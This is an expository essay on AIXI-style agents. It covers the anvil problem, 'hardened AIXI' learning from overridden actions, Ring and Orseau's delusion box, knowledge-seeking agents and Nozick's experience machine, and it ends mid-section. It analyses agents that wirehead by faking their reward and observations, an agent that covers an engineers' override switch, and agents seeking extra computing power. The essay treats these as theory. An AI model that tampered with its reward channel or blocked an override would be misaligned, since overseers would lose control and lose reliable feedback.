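All of this assumes that missing probability means death. Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later questioned this in *Value Under Ignorance*, where he and Wyeth write that they know of no strong arguments that the measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, his short introduction to the later paper, Wyeth writes that he does not think the interpretation "has been sufficiently justified".

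Meulemans and colleagues take neither side and describe a semimeasure as a random sequence that may be finite or infinite. Probability can go missing when the machine is in no danger, because a program can get stuck in a calculation that has nothing to do with AIXI's hardware. The machine can also be destroyed without any missing probability, since a program that simulates the laboratory may go on writing dark percepts after the anvil lands.

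Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops has merely failed to predict what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every ordinary probability distribution that results from assigning the missing probability to the possible continuations.

In their example with strings of zeros and ones, "0" and "1" each get probability 1/4, so half the probability is missing. Suppose an agent earns 1 if the first symbol is a one and 0 otherwise. If the missing half means death and death pays 0, the expected reward is 1/4. If it means ignorance, the probability of a one could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the agent needs a rule for choosing. A pessimistic agent uses the lowest probability and expects 1/4. Solomonoff normalization ignores the programs that have stopped and gives 1/2.

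For the pessimistic rule, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db,$$

which adds up, over every level $b$, the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to utilities of at least $b$. It equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set allows. They prove that if rewards are non-negative and can be 0, this gives exactly AIXI's usual value. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which is also what death pays. AIXI's choices therefore cannot reveal whether it is afraid of dying or is pessimistic about what it cannot predict.

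The two readings give different values when the lowest possible reward is not 0. In the perilous environment the rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3 instead of 2/3, so it beats playing safe, which has a value of 1. The agent therefore avoids the risky action if the missing probability means death, but takes it if the missing probability is merely unknown.

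The pessimistic reading also removes the problem with shifted rewards. If every reward falls by 1, the worst continuation also falls by 1 per step, so the order of the policies stays the same. In the button example, if rewards can go as low as −1, pressing the button is worth −100, and the agent again prefers a life worth −80. So Theorem 8 applies to agents that value missing probability at 0, but need not hold for agents that treat it as ignorance.

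Pessimism also has a technical advantage. For a suitable utility function, a program can produce rising estimates that converge to the pessimistic value. This is generally not possible for the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalize instead. Normalization would make shifts in reward harmless too, but it would remove every history that ends, so the agent could represent death only as something like a blank screen.

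Someone who interprets missing probability as death can still choose what value to give death. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which can assign a separate value to each history that ends. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make little difference. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$, waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever gives no reward.

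### What remains of the anvil argument

On the death reading, AIXI's later choices count only in histories where another percept arrives, so it does not plan as though it will always be there to choose again. Yudkowsky's argument requires that it does. By Theorem 7, AIXI would not drop the anvil if it were certain that doing so would end its percepts and it had a job that gave it any positive reward.

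However, no theorem shows that AIXI would expect an anvil to end its percepts. Suppose AIXI watches anvils crush other machines. A hypothesis on which its own percepts stop when an anvil hits it predicts these observations as well as the normalized version, on which the percepts continue. Evidence from other machines therefore cannot favour the first hypothesis over the second, which is a precise form of Bensinger's complaint.

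AIXI can survive partial damage and learn from it, so evidence can favour the prediction of a dark screen with a reward of 0. AIXI can learn more about the anvil from a damaged sensor than from any number of risks it has survived. Until it has such experience, its choice depends on the prior, and neither paper calculates how much probability is missing after an anvil falls.

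## What AIXI can learn when its actions are overridden

A damaged camera changes what AIXI sees, and AIXI can learn from that. Damage to the part of the machine that selects actions is harder for AIXI to detect, because it plans its actions and does not predict them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI might keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

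Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter disagreed for some time about whether engineers could use electrodes in AIXI's hardware to teach it that its thinking is physical. Hutter thought AIXI would cope, and he likes to point out that people who believed in souls got along fine. They then found that they had been assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. AIXI's definition doesn't specify this, and in 2024 Wyeth published a rule that he believes would keep AIXI away from the anvil.

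### Two ways to complete the definition

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward. This definition determines its action after every history it can produce itself, but not after off-policy histories, which contain at least one action that AIXI would not have chosen. Suppose AIXI's best first move is to pull the left lever. Two policies that pull left and then behave identically have the same expected reward, even if one of them would do something foolish after pulling right, so the definition does not distinguish between them. Wyeth and Hutter concede in a footnote that an optimal policy may deviate from the formula for AIXI's choice after an off-policy history.

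The obvious solution is to apply the formula to whatever history is recorded. The resulting agent has no official name, so I'll call it plain AIXI. It treats the recorded actions as its own and does the best it can from there.

Wyeth compares it to someone who takes over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the game's rules.

Wyeth's alternative discards the recorded actions and keeps only the percepts. The agent works out what AIXI would have done first and pairs that action with the first percept. It then works out what AIXI would have done next, and so on up to the present. With $\pi$ for AIXI's policy and $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, the recomputed actions are

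$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

and the agent attempts $a^*_t$ in cycle $t$. It needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that it always recomputes the same actions. Wyeth now calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. Approximating it is no harder in principle than approximating AIXI, although the computation at step $t$ takes about $t$ times as long. If nobody interferes, the recomputed actions match the record and the two agents behave identically.

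Wyeth's proposal resembles the "reality check" defined for any agent in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021). An agent with a reality check compares the recorded actions with those it would have taken and, after a mismatch, repeats one fixed action forever. Hardened AIXI instead continues from the recomputed history. Alexander and colleagues studied environments that simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in other circumstances. One of them rewards the agent only if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero. In such environments, what the agent would do after impossible histories affects its actual reward.

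### A switch that controls the arm

Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm and receives a reward of 1 whenever the arm moves right and 0 whenever it moves left. The arm slips and moves the wrong way 1% of the time. Engineers have installed a switch that, while on, replaces AIXI's choice with "left" and records "left" as the action. AIXI's camera shows the switch and the arm.

The obedient-arm hypothesis is that the arm follows AIXI's choice whether the switch is on or off. The override hypothesis is that the arm receives "left" while the switch is on, whatever AIXI chooses. The override hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, so it starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

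The engineers turn the switch on, AIXI chooses "right", and the arm moves left. Plain AIXI finds "left" in its record and sees the arm go left. Both hypotheses gave this a probability of 99%, so their weights stay the same. As far as plain AIXI can tell, someone chose a bad action and the arm carried it out correctly.

Hardened AIXI recomputes its choice and gets "right". The obedient-arm hypothesis gave a movement to the left a probability of only 1%, while the override hypothesis gave it 99%. The override hypothesis therefore gains a factor of 99 each time this happens:

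| Times the arm went left with the switch on | Plain AIXI's belief in the override | Hardened AIXI's belief in the override |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Suppose the engineers will leave the switch on for the next 100 steps unless AIXI spends one of those steps covering it. Plain AIXI expects a total of 98.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 98.0 if it covers it, so it leaves the switch alone and collects about 1. After two overrides, hardened AIXI expects about 10 from leaving the switch alone and 98 from covering it, so it covers it. Plain AIXI goes wrong because it expects to choose "right" in all 100 steps, and its record contains no evidence against this.

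If the switch had disabled the motor without changing the record, plain AIXI would have learned the lesson too. Its record would contain "right" while its camera showed the arm going left, so it would treat the switch as a fault in the arm. The difficulty arises only if the interference also changes the record.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same pattern in learning algorithms that a computer can run. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves are random. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that values each situation as if the agent will make the best available move next. It still headed for the whisky after 100 million training steps, while algorithms that took the altered moves into account avoided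 it. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky too if it observed the moves it chose rather than the altered ones. Hardened AIXI recovers its chosen moves by recalculating them.

### The equivalence theorem

Let $f(a' \mid a, \ldots)$ be the probability that the machine carries out action $a'$ when the agent attempts $a$. This probability may also depend on earlier percepts and on the actions carried out so far. While the switch is on, $f(\text{left} \mid \text{right}) = 1$.

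There are two ways to describe this interference. One can treat it as damage to the agent, so that a corrupted agent $f \circ \pi$ acts in the original environment $\mu$. Or one can treat it as part of the world, so that an intact agent acts in a larger environment $\mu_f$, which changes each attempted action before passing it to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i, a'_{<i}, e_{<i}).$$

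Here $\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the first $t$ percepts given the first $t$ actions. Wyeth proved that, for hardened AIXI, the two descriptions give every sequence of percepts the same probability. With $\pi_H$ for hardened AIXI and a superscript for the agent acting in each environment,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_H}(a'e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*e_{1:t}).$$

Because the percepts include the rewards, hardened AIXI with corrupted actions also has the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI in a world that contains the corruption: $V^{f \circ \pi_H}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}$.

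The proof relies on the fact that hardened AIXI's attempts depend only on its percepts, so the actions it attempts are always $a^*$. The probability of the corrupted actions $a'$ and the percepts $e$ is then $\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t})$ times the product of the $f$ terms, with $a^*_i$ as the attempted action in each term. Summing over $a'$ gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a^*_{1:t})$, and ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ also attempts $a^*$. The proof fails for plain AIXI because its later attempts depend on the corrupted actions in its record.

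If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is also computable and belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The program for $\mu_f$ doesn't have to compute AIXI's choice, because $f$ receives that choice as an input. AIXI can therefore consider environments that interfere with its machine, though not environments that run the machine.

Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI handles computable corruption optimally. Optimal here means optimal by AIXI's own standard, and AIXI can make a fatal mistake in $\mu_f$ before it learns what $f$ does. Hardened AIXI would make the same mistake with the same probability. The theorem also doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy and intervenes because of what the agent would do in other situations, since $f$ depends only on the history and the action the agent is currently attempting.

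### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Fox's reference entry on the anvil problem now mentions redefining AIXI's off-policy behaviour as a possible patch in practice. Wyeth's argument for this starts with engineers teaching AIXI how the outside world works and also tampering with its hardware without destroying it. Hardened AIXI notices that its actions go wrong in ways that fit the physics it has learned. Once it knows that physics, a rule for how damage to the machine corrupts its actions takes few extra bits to describe. The same rule predicts that an anvil would corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps with zero reward forever.

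In the earlier example of the job that pays 0.5 per step, an agent that considered permanent loss impossible would drop the anvil for a 1% chance of better pay. If tampering raises its belief in permanent loss to 90%, it will drop the anvil only if the chance of better pay is at least 47%. Unlike surviving real risks of death, surviving this training does not weaken the lesson, because each episode leaves AIXI with a percept that the obedient-arm hypothesis predicted badly.

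The inference from a switch to an anvil still relies on simplicity. The same training would also fit a hypothesis on which small injuries corrupt AIXI's actions but a crushing blow doesn't. That hypothesis needs an extra clause, and the longer the clause, the less probable AIXI considers the hypothesis. As with the blank screen, AIXI has a reason to avoid the anvil only if losing control also means losing reward.

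The argument also requires AIXI to perceive what its body does. The theorem holds without this, but if neither the observations nor the rewards reveal what the arm did, hardened AIXI has nothing to compare with its recomputed choice. Wyeth suggests that people may remember only what they perceived of their actions, not the decisions behind them, which would make them more like hardened AIXI than plain AIXI. He admits that this is far from rigorous.

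The interference has to be computable, since otherwise $\mu_f$ may lie outside the hypothesis class. The physical machine must also approximate AIXI closely, because the theorem assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices without error. Engineers also have to keep AIXI away from powerful actuators until it has learned enough about its hardware. When a commenter brought up people who feel no pain, Wyeth replied that building in something like pain would be wise, but that a sufficiently smart agent could learn to protect itself without it.

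AIXI might also learn too much from the tampering. If physics determines what the arm does whether or not anyone interferes, AIXI might conclude that its choices never have any effect. Wyeth answers that AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, while hardened AIXI can recompute them exactly. Suppose a physical model assigns 90% probability to each choice AIXI makes. Over 100 undisturbed steps, the odds of the hypothesis that the arm obeys AIXI, relative to that model, grow by a factor of about 38,000. AIXI would thus come to believe that it controls the arm except when somebody interferes.

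### Upgrades that look like damage

A real machine would recompute its past choices with an approximation of AIXI that would improve with more computing power. It might make a poor move after a brief search, then find a better one the next day after a longer search. The mismatch would look like corruption, although nobody had tampered with the machine. Wyeth thinks some approximations might conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and would then seek more computing power. He has not been able to prove this, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way.

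A commenter pointed out that such an agent could predict the effects of losing computing power more easily than those of gaining it. It can model a weaker version of itself, but it cannot work out in advance what a version ten times as capable would do. Wyeth called this a good point and described the pursuit of extra computing power as an interesting open question.

Hardened AIXI can learn about its place in the world only when something disturbs its actions. Wyeth suspects that it could not infer from the mere existence of computers that it might be running on one. It also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from facts about one's own existence and location, such as which of several identical machines one is. Wyeth is unsure whether this would matter in practice.

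### Giving up the assumption of control

Hardened AIXI still assumes that it will make every later choice itself, and treats any interference as acting on a choice it has already made. An alternative is to let the agent predict its own actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines one such agent, Self-AIXI. Wyeth's 2025 essay develops a related agent, self-reflective AIXI, which plans one step at a time and learns from experience what it will probably do later. It can learn, without recomputing its past, that radiation makes it misbehave.

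If engineers swap the wires for left and right, hardened AIXI learns to choose left when it wants the arm to go right. Self-reflective AIXI instead treats its choice as the movement that will occur, so it chooses right and the arm goes left. Wyeth finds this reasonable, because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants when it has control.

Self-prediction also has a drawback. In an example Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI jumps in because it assumes it will choose to swim. An agent that predicts its own choices may not trust itself to swim. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, it jumps only if it thinks it is more likely to swim than to sink. If it never jumps, it doesn't learn which it would have chosen.

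Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its later choices would be nearly optimal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. He had overlooked that the agent can undervalue actions it does not normally take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

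## The delusion box: agents that can fake their own observations

Radiation and overrides interfere with an agent against its interests, but an agent can also have a reason to interfere with its own inputs. AIXI's reward reaches it through a physical channel, such as a cable from a button that its trainers press, and AIXI values only what comes out of the channel. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would gain control of this channel and then stop doing what its trainers were trying to reward. Hutter wrote that an AIXI whose rewards serve its survival might hack into its reward feedback, but probably would not, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

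Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected their food to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled wireheading formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and asked which kinds of agent would do it.

### A filter that the agent can program

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's work takes place, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The agent's action in each cycle has two parts, an ordinary action $a^e_t$ for the inner environment and a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment responds with an observation $o^e_t$. The box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

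$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that changes only the reward, or with one that discards the whole observation and shows a picture the agent has chosen. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in it can react to the faking.

In this model, the agent is still outside the world and its code is safe from modification. If the inner environment is computable, so is its combination with the box, and AIXI's hypothesis class includes that combination. The delusion box problem therefore does not depend on AIXI's inability to represent itself, which causes the anvil problem. The agent knows that it programmed the box and that the observations are fake, so the "delusion" is not a false belief.

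### Four agents and what they value

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but with different utilities. Each agent has a utility function $u(h)$ that scores a history $h$, a horizon function that sets how much each future step counts, and a prior $\rho$ over environments. The reward-seeking agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, and with the universal prior this agent is AIXI.

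| Agent | Utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
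| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

In the last row, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all environments that fit the history. It falls as observations rule out environments, so the knowledge-seeker's utility rises towards 0 as the agent learns.

### The reward-seeker

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, which Ring and Orseau write as $P(DB)$, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. If the box exists, the agent can program it to output a reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it gets $r$. If there is no box, Ring and Orseau assume the most favourable case, a reward of 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, and the agent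 will use the box once

$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If the reward is 0.9, the figure is 91%.

The agent will usually give in much earlier, because this calculation favours honest work and treats a failed attempt as worth nothing. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 steps left, that honest work pays $r$ with or without a box, and that a failed attempt loses it one step. It then tries the box if

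$$100P + 99r(1-P) > 100r.$$

| Average reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold if a failed attempt loses one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The 0.01 in the second row matches the threshold of the agent that mistakenly believed the anvil could make it lose only one step. Here that belief is correct, because nothing in the model can harm the agent. Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist also does not apply here, since an agent whose code is safe does not need to worry about its survival.

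The table also shows that the agent's incentive to use the box depends on how far its ordinary reward falls short of the maximum. An agent that already earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step gains nothing by using the box.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to human drug use, with the difference that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to see the world. It has to fake only the reward and can let the rest of the observation through. Once it does so, its ordinary actions make no difference to its reward. Ring and Orseau break ties by taking the first action in alphabetical order, so an agent that was certain of the box would send the inner environment the same arbitrary action forever. (If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent has something to protect again.)

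### The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker

Suppose a robot's goal is to fill a tank, and its utility function counts the goal as reached when a gauge reads "full" three times in a row. Filling the tank and taking the readings requires 10 actions, while faking the readings takes 3 steps. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so faking is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and honest work at most $2^{-10}$. The robot uses the box if

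$$P > 2^{3-10} = 2^{-7} \approx 0.008.$$

In general, the threshold is 2^(f − r), where f is the number of faked observations and r is the number of real actions. If the real job took 4 actions, the robot would need to be 50% sure of the box; if it took 23, about one chance in a million would be enough. This is Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 2, that the goal-seeking agent will also use the box.

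These low thresholds result mostly from the horizon function. If each step of delay reduced the goal's value by 1% instead of by half, the threshold for the 10-action job would be $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. The robot would still cheat if it were nearly certain of the box, but not if the box were only a remote possibility.

Statement 3 is the same claim for the prediction-seeking agent, which aims to predict its next observation correctly. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight from its hypotheses, because the agent gave the actual observation a probability of at most 1/2. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent can therefore make up to about 1,000 errors before it has learned everything that affects its predictions. The environments with a delusion box might have a combined weight of 1/8, in which case the agent would discover that it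 is in one of them after only about 3 errors. It can then program the box to show something predictable and avoid the other errors.

Ring and Orseau compare error counts but do not calculate the value of using the box. The gain may be small. If the inner environment is deterministic, a patient agent would make at most 1,000 errors without the box, so over a million steps the box would prevent at most one error per thousand steps on average. In a noisy world, the errors would never stop, so the advantage of the box would be permanent.

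Both agents have to block out true observations to succeed. The robot must replace the true reading of its gauge, and the prediction-seeker must hide from itself whatever might surprise it. Ring and Orseau think these two resemble human drug users more closely than the reward-seeker does.

### What the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau deliberately use the terms "statements" and "arguments" instead of "theorems" and "proofs", though they say they give proofs whenever possible. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard describes the arguments for Statements 1 to 3 as formally written but incomplete proofs.

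The algebra for the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker is sound, but the argument lacks a proof that the agent will come to believe in the box. A learning agent does not know at first that part of its action is a program for a box, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. Hibbard writes that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. This is plausible for an agent that explores a lot, but a prior that deterred AIXI from exploring could also keep it away from the box.

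Hibbard also points out that the arguments work for any prior $\rho$. A more accurate prior than the universal one would not protect the agent, since it would only help the agent recognize the box. Ring and Orseau mention the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. This requirement would not protect the agent either, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

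### The knowledge-seeker

Suppose the inner environment contains a code of three binary digits, so there are eight equally likely hypotheses. The knowledge-seeker can look at one digit per step. After three steps it has ruled out seven of the eight, and $\rho(h)$ has fallen from 1 to 1/8. If it instead programs the box to show a one at every step, all eight hypotheses predict the ones, and $\rho(h)$ stays at 1.

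Orseau explained the intuition in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment because "it already knows what it would introduce, so it's not new knowledge". He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility with this property.

Statement 4 is narrower than this intuition. It says that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", where "optimal" means that the agent already knows its true environment. The agent foresees every observation correctly, but it scores itself by how much of the original prior's weight those observations would rule out, like a teacher who knows the answer and picks the most instructive experiment for a student. The program it sends to the box cannot bring $\rho(h)$ below the total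 weight of all environments with a box, so it has to look at the inner environment to do better.

Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and their discussion then describes the learning agent as the only one of the four that avoids constant use of the box. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, supports this expectation by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent's value converges to the best possible. The agent in that proof is reliable only in deterministic environments.

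A simpler argument covers a learning agent that is certain the box exists and knows how it works. For every plan that uses the box, another plan leaves it off, takes the same ordinary actions and has the agent run the box's program internally. The inner environment receives the same actions under both plans. The true observation rules out every hypothesis that the filtered one would, and perhaps more, so leaving the box off never gives a lower utility. The two plans give equal utility only if the filter hides nothing informative.

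An agent that is unsure whether the box exists has a reason to try it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the box exists, one test gives it one bit of information, and further tests add nothing. This is presumably why Statement 4 says "consistently".

The argument also depends on the agent knowing which program it sent and what that program will do. If someone erased the agent's record of the program, a faked picture could seem to give it new information. Even with a perfect record, an agent with limited computing power could surprise itself, for example by programming the box to show distant digits of π that it had never calculated, which the idealized agent would already know.

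### Whether noise would attract it

A box that only runs a program on the observation cannot produce real randomness. Suppose we add a random source, so that the agent can choose to watch static. The original knowledge-seeker would want to keep watching, because all its hypotheses are deterministic programs and each random bit rules out those holding about half of the remaining weight. After 20 random bits, $\rho(h)$ has fallen to about a millionth of its earlier value. The agent has learned something, because a deterministic program that fits the history must have those 20 bits built into it. But the bits don't help it predict the next one, and the supply never runs out.

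Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

The solution is to separate surprise from information. For one step, let $w_\nu$ be the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ and $\nu(e)$ the probability it gives to percept $e$. The agent's overall prediction is the average $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu(e)$. An entropy-seeking agent maximizes its expected surprise $H$, and an information-seeking agent maximizes the expected change in its beliefs $I$:

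$$H = -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad I = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The difference $H - I$ is the average amount of noise that the hypotheses predict. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a lamp behind a door is on, and considers both answers equally likely. It can open the door or look through a dirty window, which shows the lamp's true state 75% of the time. It can also program the box to show a lit lamp, or watch static that takes one of 16 patterns at random.

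| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Program the box to show a lit lamp | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1 | 1 |
| Look through the dirty window | 1 | 0.19 |
| Watch the static | 4 | 0 |

The entropy-seeker watches the static, while the information-seeker opens the door. Entropy and expected information gain are equal when no hypothesis contains noise, so the entropy-seeker's fault does not appear in deterministic worlds.

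*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined the information-seeking agent for hypotheses that include noise. The agent is called KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula behind $I$. The paper shows that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The agent would watch a random box only to find out what kind of randomness the box produced. If it considered two kinds equally likely, it could learn at most one bit in total from the static.

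Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It would learn nothing from a blank screen that never changes, though such a screen would suit the prediction-seeker perfectly. It would learn something by dropping an untested anvil, so Yudkowsky's phrase "just to see what happens" would fit this agent. But an agent that expected to learn nothing more if the anvil proved fatal would put the experiment off while it still had enough to learn elsewhere.

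Missing probability causes a further problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, but only with probability 0.1; otherwise the environment ends. The second produces a 0 in both with probability 0.5. Only the first action can reveal which environment the agent is in, yet an entropy-seeker that uses the unnormalized probabilities values the first at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it prefers the action from which it can learn nothing. Normalization corrects the values to 1 and 0. The agent then chooses the informative action, but ignores the 90% chance that this action will end everything.

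### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), tested computable approximations of these agents in simulated mazes. The agents were two entropy-seekers and KL-KSA, and they could sense only the walls next to them. A dispenser somewhere in the maze paid a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and this randomness also made it a source of noise.

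In the first set of runs, the agents knew the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once the entropy-seekers found it, they stayed there because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. They were not seeking the reward itself. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze than they did. In the second set, the agents also had to learn the layout. All three explored more than before, and KL-KSA explored much more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

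The comparison has a weakness because the planning method needs to know the range of possible utilities. One of the entropy-seekers has a utility with no upper limit, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose a limit arbitrarily. The experiments support the claim about noise, but none of the mazes contained a delusion box, so the claim about faked observations still depends on the mathematical arguments.

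### Adding curiosity to a reward-seeker

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking is a very specialized utility, and that designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different purposes. In the maze, for example, KL-KSA would not suit someone who wanted it to collect the rewards. Hibbard proposes basing utility on the agent's model of the world.

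Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines the two motives. It maximizes reward as AIXI does, but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. Leike and Hutter explain that BayesExp has a guarantee AIXI lacks: with suitable discounting, the average gap between its expected reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment, including noisy ones.

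An inner environment with a delusion box is one of those environments, and the best achievable reward in it is 1 per step. If an agent can never average more than 0.9 without the box, BayesExp can close the gap only by using the box almost all the time. It discovers the box by exploring, then keeps using it for the reward. The theorem thus establishes for BayesExp the step that Ring and Orseau had to assume for the reward-seeker.

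## Nozick's experience machine and the human choice to plug in

The reward-seeker and BayesExp would both use a delusion box for the reward. Many people say they would refuse a similar offer. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience by stimulating her brain. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. She need not stay outside for anyone's sake, because other people can plug in too.

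Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine limits us to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick thought this explained why people argue so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as local experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

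Nozick concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. This conclusion counts against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. It also counts against any other theory on which only mental states matter.

Nozick then imagined machines that would fix the experience machine's defects. A transformation machine would make us brave or kind before we plugged in, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced. He found these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. He suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

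### The 1989 version

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick removed the break that came every two years. The customer now enters for the rest of her life and doesn't remember entering, so knowing that her pleasures are artificial cannot spoil them. He also narrowed the question to whether this would be the best possible life, since almost anyone might prefer the machine to a life of torture. He had no objection to a short visit. He thought the machine would be less objectionable, but still objectionable, if everyone shared the same illusion.

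He added the example of a man whose friends only pretend to admire his art, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out, and his life feels wonderful. But he takes pleasure in his family because he thinks they love him, and he wants them to actually love him.

Nozick also wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. Desire-based theories, on which the best life is the one that satisfies our desires, would imply otherwise for anyone who wants to plug in. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore questions the common view that the machine refutes hedonism but not desire-based theories.

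### What a refusal can show

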